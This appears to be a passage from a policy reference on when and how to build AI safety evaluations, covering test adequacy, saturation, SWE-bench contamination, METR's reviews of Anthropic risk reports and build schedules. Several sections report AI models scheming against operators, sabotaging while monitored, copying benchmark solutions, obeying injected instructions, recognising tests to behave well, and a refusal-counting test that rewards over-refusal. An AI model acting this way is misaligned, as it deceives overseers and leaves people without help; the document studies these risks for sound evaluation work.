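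A flat curve does not prove that an old date still holds, because the measure itself has flaws. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer explains that loss also misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

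Planners can record a range of dates for when a harm might occur, along with the evidence for that range, and review both every few months and after each major new model. If finishing an evaluation too late would do much more damage than finishing it too early, they should plan for the early end of the range.

### Harm already under way

People are already suffering harm in some areas. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. World Internet Conference figures based on these reports show about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Part of the rise may come from more press coverage or changes in how the OECD gathers reports.

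Harm that is already happening is certainly near-term, so the urgency rule, read literally, applies most strongly to it, but the incidents have often already shown what a test would have found. For example, since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials, so nobody now needs an evaluation to find out whether AI can imitate a voice.

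Other decisions may still be open. A bank might need to know which security checks catch cloned voices, and a company might need to know whether its next voice model would make the fraud easier. A test is still urgent if its result could change a decision like these and would arrive in time.

Waiting for a test result can be a mistake. Suppose a fraud costs a bank's customers £1 million a month, and a £2 million safeguard has an 80% chance of halving the losses. Testing whether it works would take four months. Waiting for the result would forgo an expected £1.6 million in prevented losses (80% of £500,000 a month for four months). Buying the safeguard at once carries a 20% chance of wasting £2 million, an expected loss of £400,000. The bank should buy the safeguard now and test it later to decide whether to keep it. If the safeguard cost £20 million, the expected waste would be £4 million,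 and waiting would make more sense.

A present harm can also be an early form of a worse one. Criminals already use AI to speed up parts of cyberattacks, but an attack that AI runs alone against a well-defended hospital may still be in the future. The decision date for that worse harm may not have passed. The existing attacks are then a reason to build its test sooner, because they show that some people already have both the motive and the access.

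## When an evaluation is missing or inadequate

The urgency rule's second condition is that no "adequate or established" evaluation is available yet. An evaluation is adequate if it provides enough information about the risk to support the decision that depends on it. It is established if people widely use and accept it, regardless of its quality.

### Four states and three readings

An evaluation can have both qualities, have only one, or not exist. Having a poor test that hardly anyone uses is practically the same as having no test. The table lists three readings of the memo's phrase and shows whether a new evaluation would be needed under each.

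| State of the evaluation | Either quality fills the gap | Only adequacy fills the gap | Both are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate and established | No | No | No |
| Adequate but not established | No | No | Yes |
| Established but inadequate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Read strictly, the phrase means that a test with either quality would fill the gap. But Thurnherr and colleagues define neither word, and they may have meant the two as near-synonyms or wanted a test to have both.

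The strict reading can leave a serious gap open. Suppose every AI company reports scores on the same multiple-choice biology exam, and the last four models all scored about 95%. A ministry would learn almost nothing from a fifth 95% about whether the next model could help a novice make a pathogen, but under the strict reading, building a better test would not be urgent. That reading would also give a company that wanted to avoid closer testing a reason to make a weak test popular.

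Requiring both qualities creates the opposite problem. If a good test exists but few people know of it, building another wastes months. It would be quicker to have a second team repeat the work and to show the test to the people who must act on its results.

The most sensible reading is that only adequacy counts. But when several parties have to agree on a decision, acceptance is part of what makes a test adequate, because a regulator can't do much with a result that everyone disputes.

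### What makes an evaluation adequate

EU law has forced officials to think about this in some detail. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, and EU law also forbids regulators to impose burdens out of proportion to their purpose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, propose four criteria for whether a test provides enough information to be worth requiring:

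- **Realistic:** it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human error.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, so it is neither too easy nor too hard.
- **Specific:** it measures something tied to the risk, such as an ability that an attacker would need.
- **Rigorous:** it follows measurement science, so that it is valid and gives consistent results.

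A test can seem sound and still fail one of these criteria. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of a test that counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide. A model that refused every such question would get an excellent score but leave people in a crisis without help. The test measures refusal, which is not specific enough to the harm. Anthropic also warns that single-question tests miss people who extract harmful information gradually over a conversation, which is a failure of realism.

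Mougan and colleagues apply their criteria to three cyber tests. In their scenario, an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

| Test | What it measures | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Whether a model can exploit flaws that testers planted, when it receives the relevant pieces of code | Low, for both setup and each run |
| BountyBench | Performance on a wider range of tasks across an attack, in conditions closer to a security expert's work | Higher, because testers must set up and coordinate several systems |
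| CyberGym | Whether a model can find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws from start to finish | Apparently the highest, and rising with the number of tasks |

HonestCyberEval is the least realistic, since real attackers don't receive the faulty code in advance. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more sensitive because it covers a wider range of tasks, and CyberGym is more rigorous because it has a larger number of tasks. If a model solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way with 40 tasks and about 3 points with 1,000.

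All three tests leave out other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption. Mougan and colleagues don't think this disqualifies the tests, provided that each is specific and realistic enough for its own scenario. They suggest that a regulator could start with the cheapest test and require the others only if the model does well. Whether a test is adequate therefore depends partly on the model. HonestCyberEval may be enough for a weak model, but a model that can break into AISI's hardest simulated network would presumably pass it, and the regulator couldn't draw a conclusion from that result.

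Nobody has worked out how much information is enough. Mougan and colleagues list the minimum as an open research problem and accept that the final choice requires a value judgment. Judging whether there is enough information is easier if someone has named in advance the decision it will inform, as Irregular recommends. UK AISI reports that government testing bodies already agree that evaluations need clear objectives, often to gather evidence for or against a particular claim.

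### Saturation

Tests most often lose sensitivity through saturation, when leading systems score so high that the test can't distinguish between them. This has happened with some tests of whether AI can automate AI research. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, and Anthropic still rates the risk as low but with noticeably less confidence.

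A saturated test can still be adequate, because a very high score shows that the model has at least the ability the test requires. If someone has agreed to act at that level of ability, the next step is to act. The test is inadequate when its hardest task is easier than the dangerous one. Suppose a company would add safeguards once a model could do forty hours of expert hacking work, but the longest task in its test takes eight hours. A perfect score wouldn't show whether the model had reached the forty-hour threshold, so the company would need a harder test.

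### Counting what is missing

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looks for gaps in existing tests by sorting and counting 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks. The categories are the 13 abilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to consider. Five of the benchmarks are among those that leading developers report most often, and the sixth is a newer, harder exam.

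There were too many questions to sort by hand, so a language model sorted them. To check its work, experts labelled 597 of the questions. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
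| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication, self-improvement or self-modification | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

One question can fall under several headings. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance.

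The zeros describe only six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks, as well as the confidential tests that companies commission from outside organisations. Their survey of developers found that OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on SecureBio's biology tests, which are not among the six. The count of 17 questions on weapons therefore understates how much testing was going on.

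A later inventory, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), found 40 safety tests for AI agents (systems that can use tools and take actions) published between April 2023 and March 2026. Six mainly concern autonomy and control. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. AgentMisalignment covers attempts to avoid oversight, and SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out hidden sabotage while another system watches it.

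So two of the three areas with no questions in the first count do have tests. The inventory has no category for the third, AI research ability, but at least one company, Anthropic, has tests for it, though they are saturated. A planner who took the zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* as proof that no tests existed would have planned three new ones, when for at least two of the areas it would have been better to check the existing tests first.

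### Why counts do not measure adequacy

Large counts mislead even more than zeros. *Bench-2-CoP* maps 88.2% of its questions to the risk of harmful manipulation, but nearly all of these are about hallucination or bias, and only 642 concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. About 88,600 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and any wrong answer on it counted as a hallucination. For loss of control, 813 of the 844 questions fall under misalignment with human values, and most of those test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams, which it could know and still ignore.

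Counting whole benchmarks is better, but it has the same weakness. Li and colleagues found seven that mainly cover risks from an agent's memory, and the six devoted entirely to the subject all involve an attacker tampering with stored information. None covers the more ordinary failure in which an agent's working memory fills up, it summarises what came before, and the summary can leave out an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything".

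Two tests of the same risk can also give opposite results. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, two of which, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Nearly every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but none of the 50 InjecAgent attacks did. Ten of the twelve models resisted every InjecAgent attack, so the benchmark's scores barely distinguished them. A planner who had seen only those scores would have thought the problem was solved.

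The four rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is to be expected, since the benchmarks cover three different risks and a model can be good at resisting one and bad at another. A good score in one area therefore can't replace a missing test in another.

Small changes to a test can matter as much as the choice of test. In one of the six autonomy benchmarks, removing one tool reduced a model's rate of scheming against its operators from 59% to 3%. All six run in isolated test environments, and only one had been through peer review by early 2026. The benchmarks are evidence that work on these risks has started, but not that a regulator could rely on the results.

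Counting evaluations is still useful for finding possible gaps. Someone then has to search for unpublished or less familiar tests and judge each one by what it measures. One good uplift study might fill a gap, even though it would add only one to the count.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how an established test can become inadequate. It is a set of programming tasks from real software projects, with automatic tests that check a model's solutions. OpenAI published it in August 2024 to try to fix problems that made some tasks in an earlier version impossible. Its scores became standard in announcements of new models. It was also somewhat relevant to safety, because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its framework for dangerous abilities.

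OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, contamination (material from the benchmark had leaked into models' training data) and faulty tests. Epoch AI, a research group, notes in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The two faults push scores in opposite directions, since a model scores too high when it has already seen the answer and too low when the test rejects its correct answer. These errors do not necessarily cancel out, and their sizes differ from model to model.

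OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an automatic screen flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one, and a human researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 faulty. Five software developers separately reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 faulty. In one task, the instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

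The top score of 80.3% means the best model solved about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. It may have passed some of these without cheating, since one of the faults was tests so lax that they accepted incomplete work, but it may have cheated on others. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June, after finding that some models copied the solution from a project's stored history.

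OpenAI did not name another replacement. Its two audits were within five months of each other, and both concerned ordinary programming, where answers are fairly easy to check and thousands of people use the results. Tests for rarer dangers have fewer users to notice mistakes.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Epoch AI has also started a benchmark auditing initiative, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Audit trails would also help anyone applying the urgency rule, who needs to know when someone last checked a test and on which models. A test's popularity is no substitute for this information, since SWE-bench Verified was still a standard test when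 OpenAI found that it no longer worked.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Auditors could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified one by one. Evidence about whether a model would act against its operators' wishes is harder to judge, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check it against.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from such misalignment is low. Two of its reasons are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed, partly because of the company's own alignment tests.

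In October, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. But they found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

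An evaluation can be inadequate because it lacks sensitivity. If a test would probably give the same result whether the risk was low or high, its result is no reason to believe the risk is low, no matter how many tests the company ran.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. Anthropic concedes some of the same weaknesses. The limitations it lists include that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

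The same evidence can be adequate for one decision and inadequate for another. If a company only needs to know whether its current models could cause a catastrophe, evidence that their abilities are limited may be enough. That will no longer be enough once the models improve, and a company that wants to deploy much stronger models will need evidence about their behaviour. The urgency rule would therefore call for the evaluation that the next model will make necessary, and the company should recognise that need before the model exists.

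METR's doubts are an example of a wider problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". Results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Tests can overstate a system's effects or miss them. In the laboratory trial described earlier, AI helped novices much less than its written test scores suggested, while OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o missed the model's tendency to flatter users, which did real damage. A roadmap on the OECD's AI policy site recommends closing the gap by testing systems throughout their life, not only before release.

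Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, uses a similar name in *The Evals Gap* (2024) for a slightly different problem, a shortage of good tests. Apollo warned that policymakers and companies overestimated how many good safety tests existed and underestimated how long they take to build. The Safety Report's gap would remain even if every risk had a test, so a planner who has found one still has to ask whether its results hold outside the test.

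### A test inside one company

The memo sets the condition that no evaluation is "available" but doesn't specify to whom. Suppose an AI company has an excellent test for whether a model can speed up AI research, and nobody outside the company has seen it. The company can use the test to decide on a release, but it is no help to a government deciding whether to regulate such research or to a rival company with a similar model.

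METR's second review of Anthropic shows how much access can matter. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the company's February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and a large amount of unpublished data. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

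Outsiders can now use that judgment, but they can't fully check it. At the same time, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, with much of the detail removed by Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is fair, since publishing the details could increase the risk that METR was measuring.

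A private test should therefore count as available only to people who can get its results and have good grounds to trust them, such as their own access to the test or a report from an independent reviewer who had access. For everyone else the test is missing, but they may be able to negotiate access to it, which could take weeks, instead of building a new one, which might take most of a year. If the company refuses, or if the test works only on the company's own models, a government should plan as though the test did not exist.

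### A model that recognises the test

Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may be more common than it believes. How much this matters depends on the test's purpose.

When a model might hold back or notice that it is being tested, reassuring results lose their value, while alarming ones mostly keep it. Success on a test of ability is still evidence of that ability, but failure may mean that the model held back. In a test of behaviour, misbehaviour is still cause for concern, but good behaviour may show only that the model noticed the test.

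Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model could recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned. Their test catches 90% of misaligned models that don't recognise it and never flags a well-behaved one. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1%. But if a misaligned model would recognise the test 80% of the time and then behave well, the test would catch only 18% of misaligned models, and a pass would lower the chance to just over 8%.

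Repeating a test doesn't help much if the model recognises it as a test for the same reason each time. A test that was adequate for last year's models could be inadequate for this year's, even with the same tasks and scoring.

Planners should treat such a test as inadequate for decisions that depend on a reassuring result, and this would normally satisfy the urgency rule's second condition. But a replacement built in a hurry is likely to be just as recognisable, because realism takes more resources to add than most other features. Until someone builds a more realistic test, planners may learn more from monitoring a model's ordinary work than from another clean score.

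## How long evaluations take to build and when work must start

The time it takes to replace an inadequate test depends mostly on the kind of test needed. Adapting a published set of questions can take five weeks, while a laboratory trial with human participants can take more than a year.

### Build times for four kinds of test

In November 2024, Apollo Research estimated that one suite of high-quality tests can take a small team several months of full-time work. Running the tests was often about 10% of the total effort and cost, so a funder who pays only for running them leaves most of the work unfunded. These are one organisation's rules of thumb, and the time varies a lot with the kind of test.

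Question sets are usually the quickest evaluations to build, especially if the questions already exist. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers adapt published tests for a shared library in five weeks. They spend the first week learning the system, then write a plan, build the test and check each other's work. A model's score on the adapted test should be within 5% of the published result. At first it often isn't, because the original developers didn't report all their settings, and someone has to track down the cause of the difference.

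Writing the questions can cost much more. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and the cost of LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, at $2.9 million.

Tests for AI agents take longer to build because developers need to know how hard each task is for people. METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks to find out how long they take. It published its first results in March 2025. Ten months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR did other work in those months, so the expansion may have needed less time. But creating long tasks is hard to speed up. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026),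 METR's David Rein explains that long tasks require rarer specialists and cost more, and that more of the people who try them fail.

Simulated networks take more engineering than standard hacking exercises, which hide a piece of text on a vulnerable server and only check whether the model finds it. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a realistic network also needs several operating systems, firewalls between machines, false leads and monitoring that might catch the intruder. The clues have to fit together, so that a document on one machine might reveal something useful about another. Ghanem suspects that few such networks exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real ones.

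AISI was already building networks when Ghanem gave this talk in February 2025. About a year later, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* presented results from two of them, one used for a 32-step attack on a company and the other for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI also tested seven models during that year, so a year is only a rough upper limit on the remaining build time.

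Once a network exists, using it is cheap. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, one long attempt cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Trials with human participants are the slowest of the four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes comprehensive studies of AI's effect on real weapons development as rare, expensive and limited by legal and ethical concerns. The novice laboratory trial described earlier avoided some of these limits by using harmless materials, and is the best-documented example of what such a study requires.

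### The novice trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. They had goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

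The number of participants depended on how many the team expected to succeed. The planning assumptions, based on simulations of the tasks, turned out to be far too optimistic for two of the three:

| Share who succeeded | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: actual | With AI: assumed | With AI: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
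| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that there were so few successes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. If AI had doubled the odds of completing all three tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

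The finer measurements were more favourable to AI. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. A small benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the trial is good evidence against a very large one.

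Some of the shortfall may have come from how people used the models. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice has little chance of recognising as wrong. A practised user might have caught more of these errors.

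The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped run it. A large question set costs a similar amount, so METR thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of capable staff, especially people who can manage the operation.

The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared on 18 February 2026. By then o3, one of the main models in the trial, had been out for ten months, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. Someone applying the urgency rule would want an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models, but Hong and colleagues caution that their findings may not be a suitable one.

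### What can shorten the work

Software can do much of the work of building evaluations. AISI has released Inspect Cyber, an open-source package for building hacking exercises and simulated networks, so researchers don't have to start from scratch. Anthropic's Petri and Bloom automate tests of model behavior that developers would otherwise have to write one situation at a time.

Judging whether a test measures the right thing is harder to automate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes dealing with models that recognise they are being tested as harder than sampling their behaviour with tools like Petri. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but does not know whether they are feasible.

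Automatic grading also needs checking, as the Petunia Task showed. Even when Abbas and colleagues adapt existing tests, people read the records of individual runs to make sure a model failed because the task was hard and not because a tool was broken. They have to repeat some of these checks whenever the test changes.

Software also does little to speed up the start of a project. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that turning an abstract danger into suitable tests requires an "enormous amount of threat modeling". Human trials also need ethics approval and volunteers, and faster software does not shorten eight weeks of laboratory work.

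Suppose a twelve-month project includes three months of writing tasks and software, and a tool makes that part ten times as fast. The project still takes 9.3 months, but a planner who applied the tenfold speed-up to the whole project would expect it to take about five weeks.

METR expects future trials to be quicker now that a team has worked out how to run one. Most of the costs are fixed, so it is fairly easy to add another model once the participants are in place. Past experience helps less with new kinds of trial. A study of whether AI helps experts design new weapons would need scarcer participants, and success would be harder to define.

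### Why the test has to be ready before the model

Outside evaluators usually get a new model shortly before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access up to 30 days before release.

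None of these periods is long enough to build most of the tests described above. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design a new method, adapt an old one or even repeat a failed test. They can run tools they already have and look for obvious problems.

Even a finished test may take more than a week to run. METR's agent suite involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take one day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Evaluators have to learn how the new model behaves and choose suitable tools for it, and the infrastructure often breaks. People then review runs in which the model may have cheated.

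Longer access would allow better elicitation and more repeated runs, but evaluators would still need to prepare beforehand. Even 30 days is far less than the several months Apollo Research suggests for a new evaluation suite, and a company may still be changing the model during that time.

Evaluators can do much of the preparation with older models, such as checking that the tasks work, finding out how long people need for them and training the automatic grader against expert judgments. Google DeepMind also describes setting the warning level low enough that models reach it some months before they gain the dangerous ability. If a company needs six months to prepare its safeguards, the test should give a warning when the company thinks the danger is at least six months away. This depends on a forecast, and the earlier sections showed that forecasts can be very wrong.

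Another way to get an early warning is to spend more on running the tests. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, observes that reasoning models do better with more computing power, and that the price of any given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. So an ability that appears only in a very expensive run today may soon be available to almost anyone. Cottier estimates that thorough testing could cost millions of dollars a year. That weakens Apollo Research's rule of thumb that running the tests is a small part of the cost, at least for evaluators who want to see what next year's cheap models will do.

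### The latest start date

A planner can work backwards from the harm to find the last date on which work can begin:

**latest start date = date of possible harm − time to run the test and act on the result − development time**

The slack is the time between now and that date. One hypothetical evaluation is a trial of whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, and another tests whether a chatbot gives harmful advice to people in a crisis.

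| | Human trial | Chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm possible in | 18 months | 4 months |
| Time to run the test and act | 4 months | 1 month |
| Development time | 12 months | 2 months |
| Latest start date | month 2 | month 1 |
| Latest start date if development takes 20% longer | 0.4 months ago | month 0.6 |

A percentage overrun is more likely to make the trial late than the chatbot test, even though the trial has two months of slack and the chatbot test has one. If work starts now, the trial's development can run over by about 17% without missing its deadline, and the chatbot test's by 50%. A 20% overrun would add 2.4 months to the trial's development, for a total of 14.4, making it about twelve days late even if work starts today. The same overrun would add only 0.4 months to the chatbot test, and work on it could still wait more than two weeks.

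A 20% overrun is not a particularly pessimistic assumption for a new kind of study. Hong and colleagues had to lower the passing standard for their warm-up task on the second day because so few participants met it, and they later lowered the standard for producing the virus. These changes may not have delayed the trial, but small pilots miss problems of this kind. Planners should therefore calculate the start date from a cautious estimate of development time rather than the most likely one.

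The four months allowed for running the trial and acting on its result are also optimistic. The real trial's sessions lasted two months, and publication took almost six more. If we allow eight months instead of four, work in the invented case would have had to start two months ago, and that still leaves no time to act on the result. A team can shorten the wait by giving decision-makers the main result in confidence before writing the paper.

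Decision-makers can also shorten their own part of the schedule by starting work on safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, as METR recommends. METR reports that the filters companies now use against requests about biological and other weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If starting early cut the time to run the trial and act from four months to two, the latest start date would move to month 4. The trial could then overrun by 20% and still finish in time if it started within about a month and a half.

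Sometimes the latest start date has already passed. In the hospital example, work on the five-month test should have started three months ago. The ministry could decide without the test or look for one that already exists. For the hospital's later decision in month 12, work could start as late as month 7, minus the time the test takes to run.

### Keeping a slow test useful

Even a test finished on schedule can be out of date. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every four to five months. If that continues, models will be able to complete tasks five to eight times as long by the end of a year spent building a test. A test designed around tasks just beyond current models will then be saturated when it is delivered.

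METR's expanded agent suite came out in January 2026, and the progress report covering December to February already described it as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guessed that agents would manage tasks of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 and doubted that colleagues could create enough new tasks to measure this.

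AISI's networks lasted only a little longer as tests. Within months of AISI's paper, Claude Mythos Preview completed both networks, the larger one in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The results of human trials usually go out of date sooner than the methods. Later studies can use the internet-only group in the novice trial as a baseline for how rarely beginners succeed without AI. But a method can also stop working. METR compared software developers' speed with and without AI, but now considers that method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, and others used several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

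Building an evaluation in stages makes both kinds of ageing less of a problem. In the invented trial, the team could run existing question sets in the first month or two, run a pilot with twenty novices by month 5, and finish preparing the full trial by month 12. If eight of the ten novices with AI succeeded in the pilot and only one of the ten without it did, the company would have good reason to strengthen its safeguards at once. If three succeeded with AI and one without, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the pilot would still show whether the tasks were too hard. Scoring each step, as Hong and colleagues did, gets more information from a small group than counting only those who finish.

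To build a simulated network, a team can start by having an expert work through a hacking task with the model. Ghanem uses such sessions to see how much help a model needs and where it gets stuck. They don't produce a score that a regulator could compare across models, but they can show within days that a planned network would be too easy. The team can then add defences or longer routes before it finishes building the network.

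Building an evaluation in stages has drawbacks. Each early version takes staff away from the final one, and people may treat a rough result as adequate. High scores on the early question sets in the invented trial would also be weak evidence of safety or danger, because leading models already beat experts on most biology benchmarks. The team should decide beforehand which early results would justify action and which would only change the design.

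METR proposes a longer-term version of the same idea. Companies would run quick benchmarks on every new model, and a full human trial about twice a year would check whether those benchmarks still predicted what people could do. If necessary, new participants could join continuously as new models came out. Companies launched four new leading models during the novice trial, so testing several together makes more sense than starting a separate trial for each.

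This schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company can't tighten the safeguards on a model after publishing its weights, so if it plans to publish them, the trial has to finish first. An early pilot is then useful mainly as a reason to postpone the release.

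## Putting several evaluations in order

The urgency rule can mark several evaluations as urgent, but it doesn't rank them. Three classic results from scheduling theory, the mathematics of ordering jobs when machines or people are scarce, can. They date from 1955, 1956 and 1968, and each assumes a single machine that does one job at a time. None of them concerns AI, and Thurnherr and colleagues do not mention them. This reference makes its own application of them, treating the development team as the machine and the evaluations as the jobs.

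Suppose one team has to build four evaluations. All the numbers are invented.

| Evaluation | Months to build | Latest useful delivery | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot advice on self-harm | 2 | month 3 | 3 |
| B: cyber attack | 5 | month 8 | 8 |
| C: novice biology trial | 12 | month 14 | 10 |
| D: election persuasion | 4 | month 6 | 4 |

A test's deadline is the latest date it can be delivered and still leave time to run it and act on the result. Its weight is the value of having it by that date. We assume for now that the team knows these weights, and discuss in a later section whether anyone can estimate them.

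If the team worked from the most severe risk to the least, in the order C, B, D, A, it would finish C in month 12 and deliver the other three evaluations too late, for a total weight of 10 out of a possible 25.

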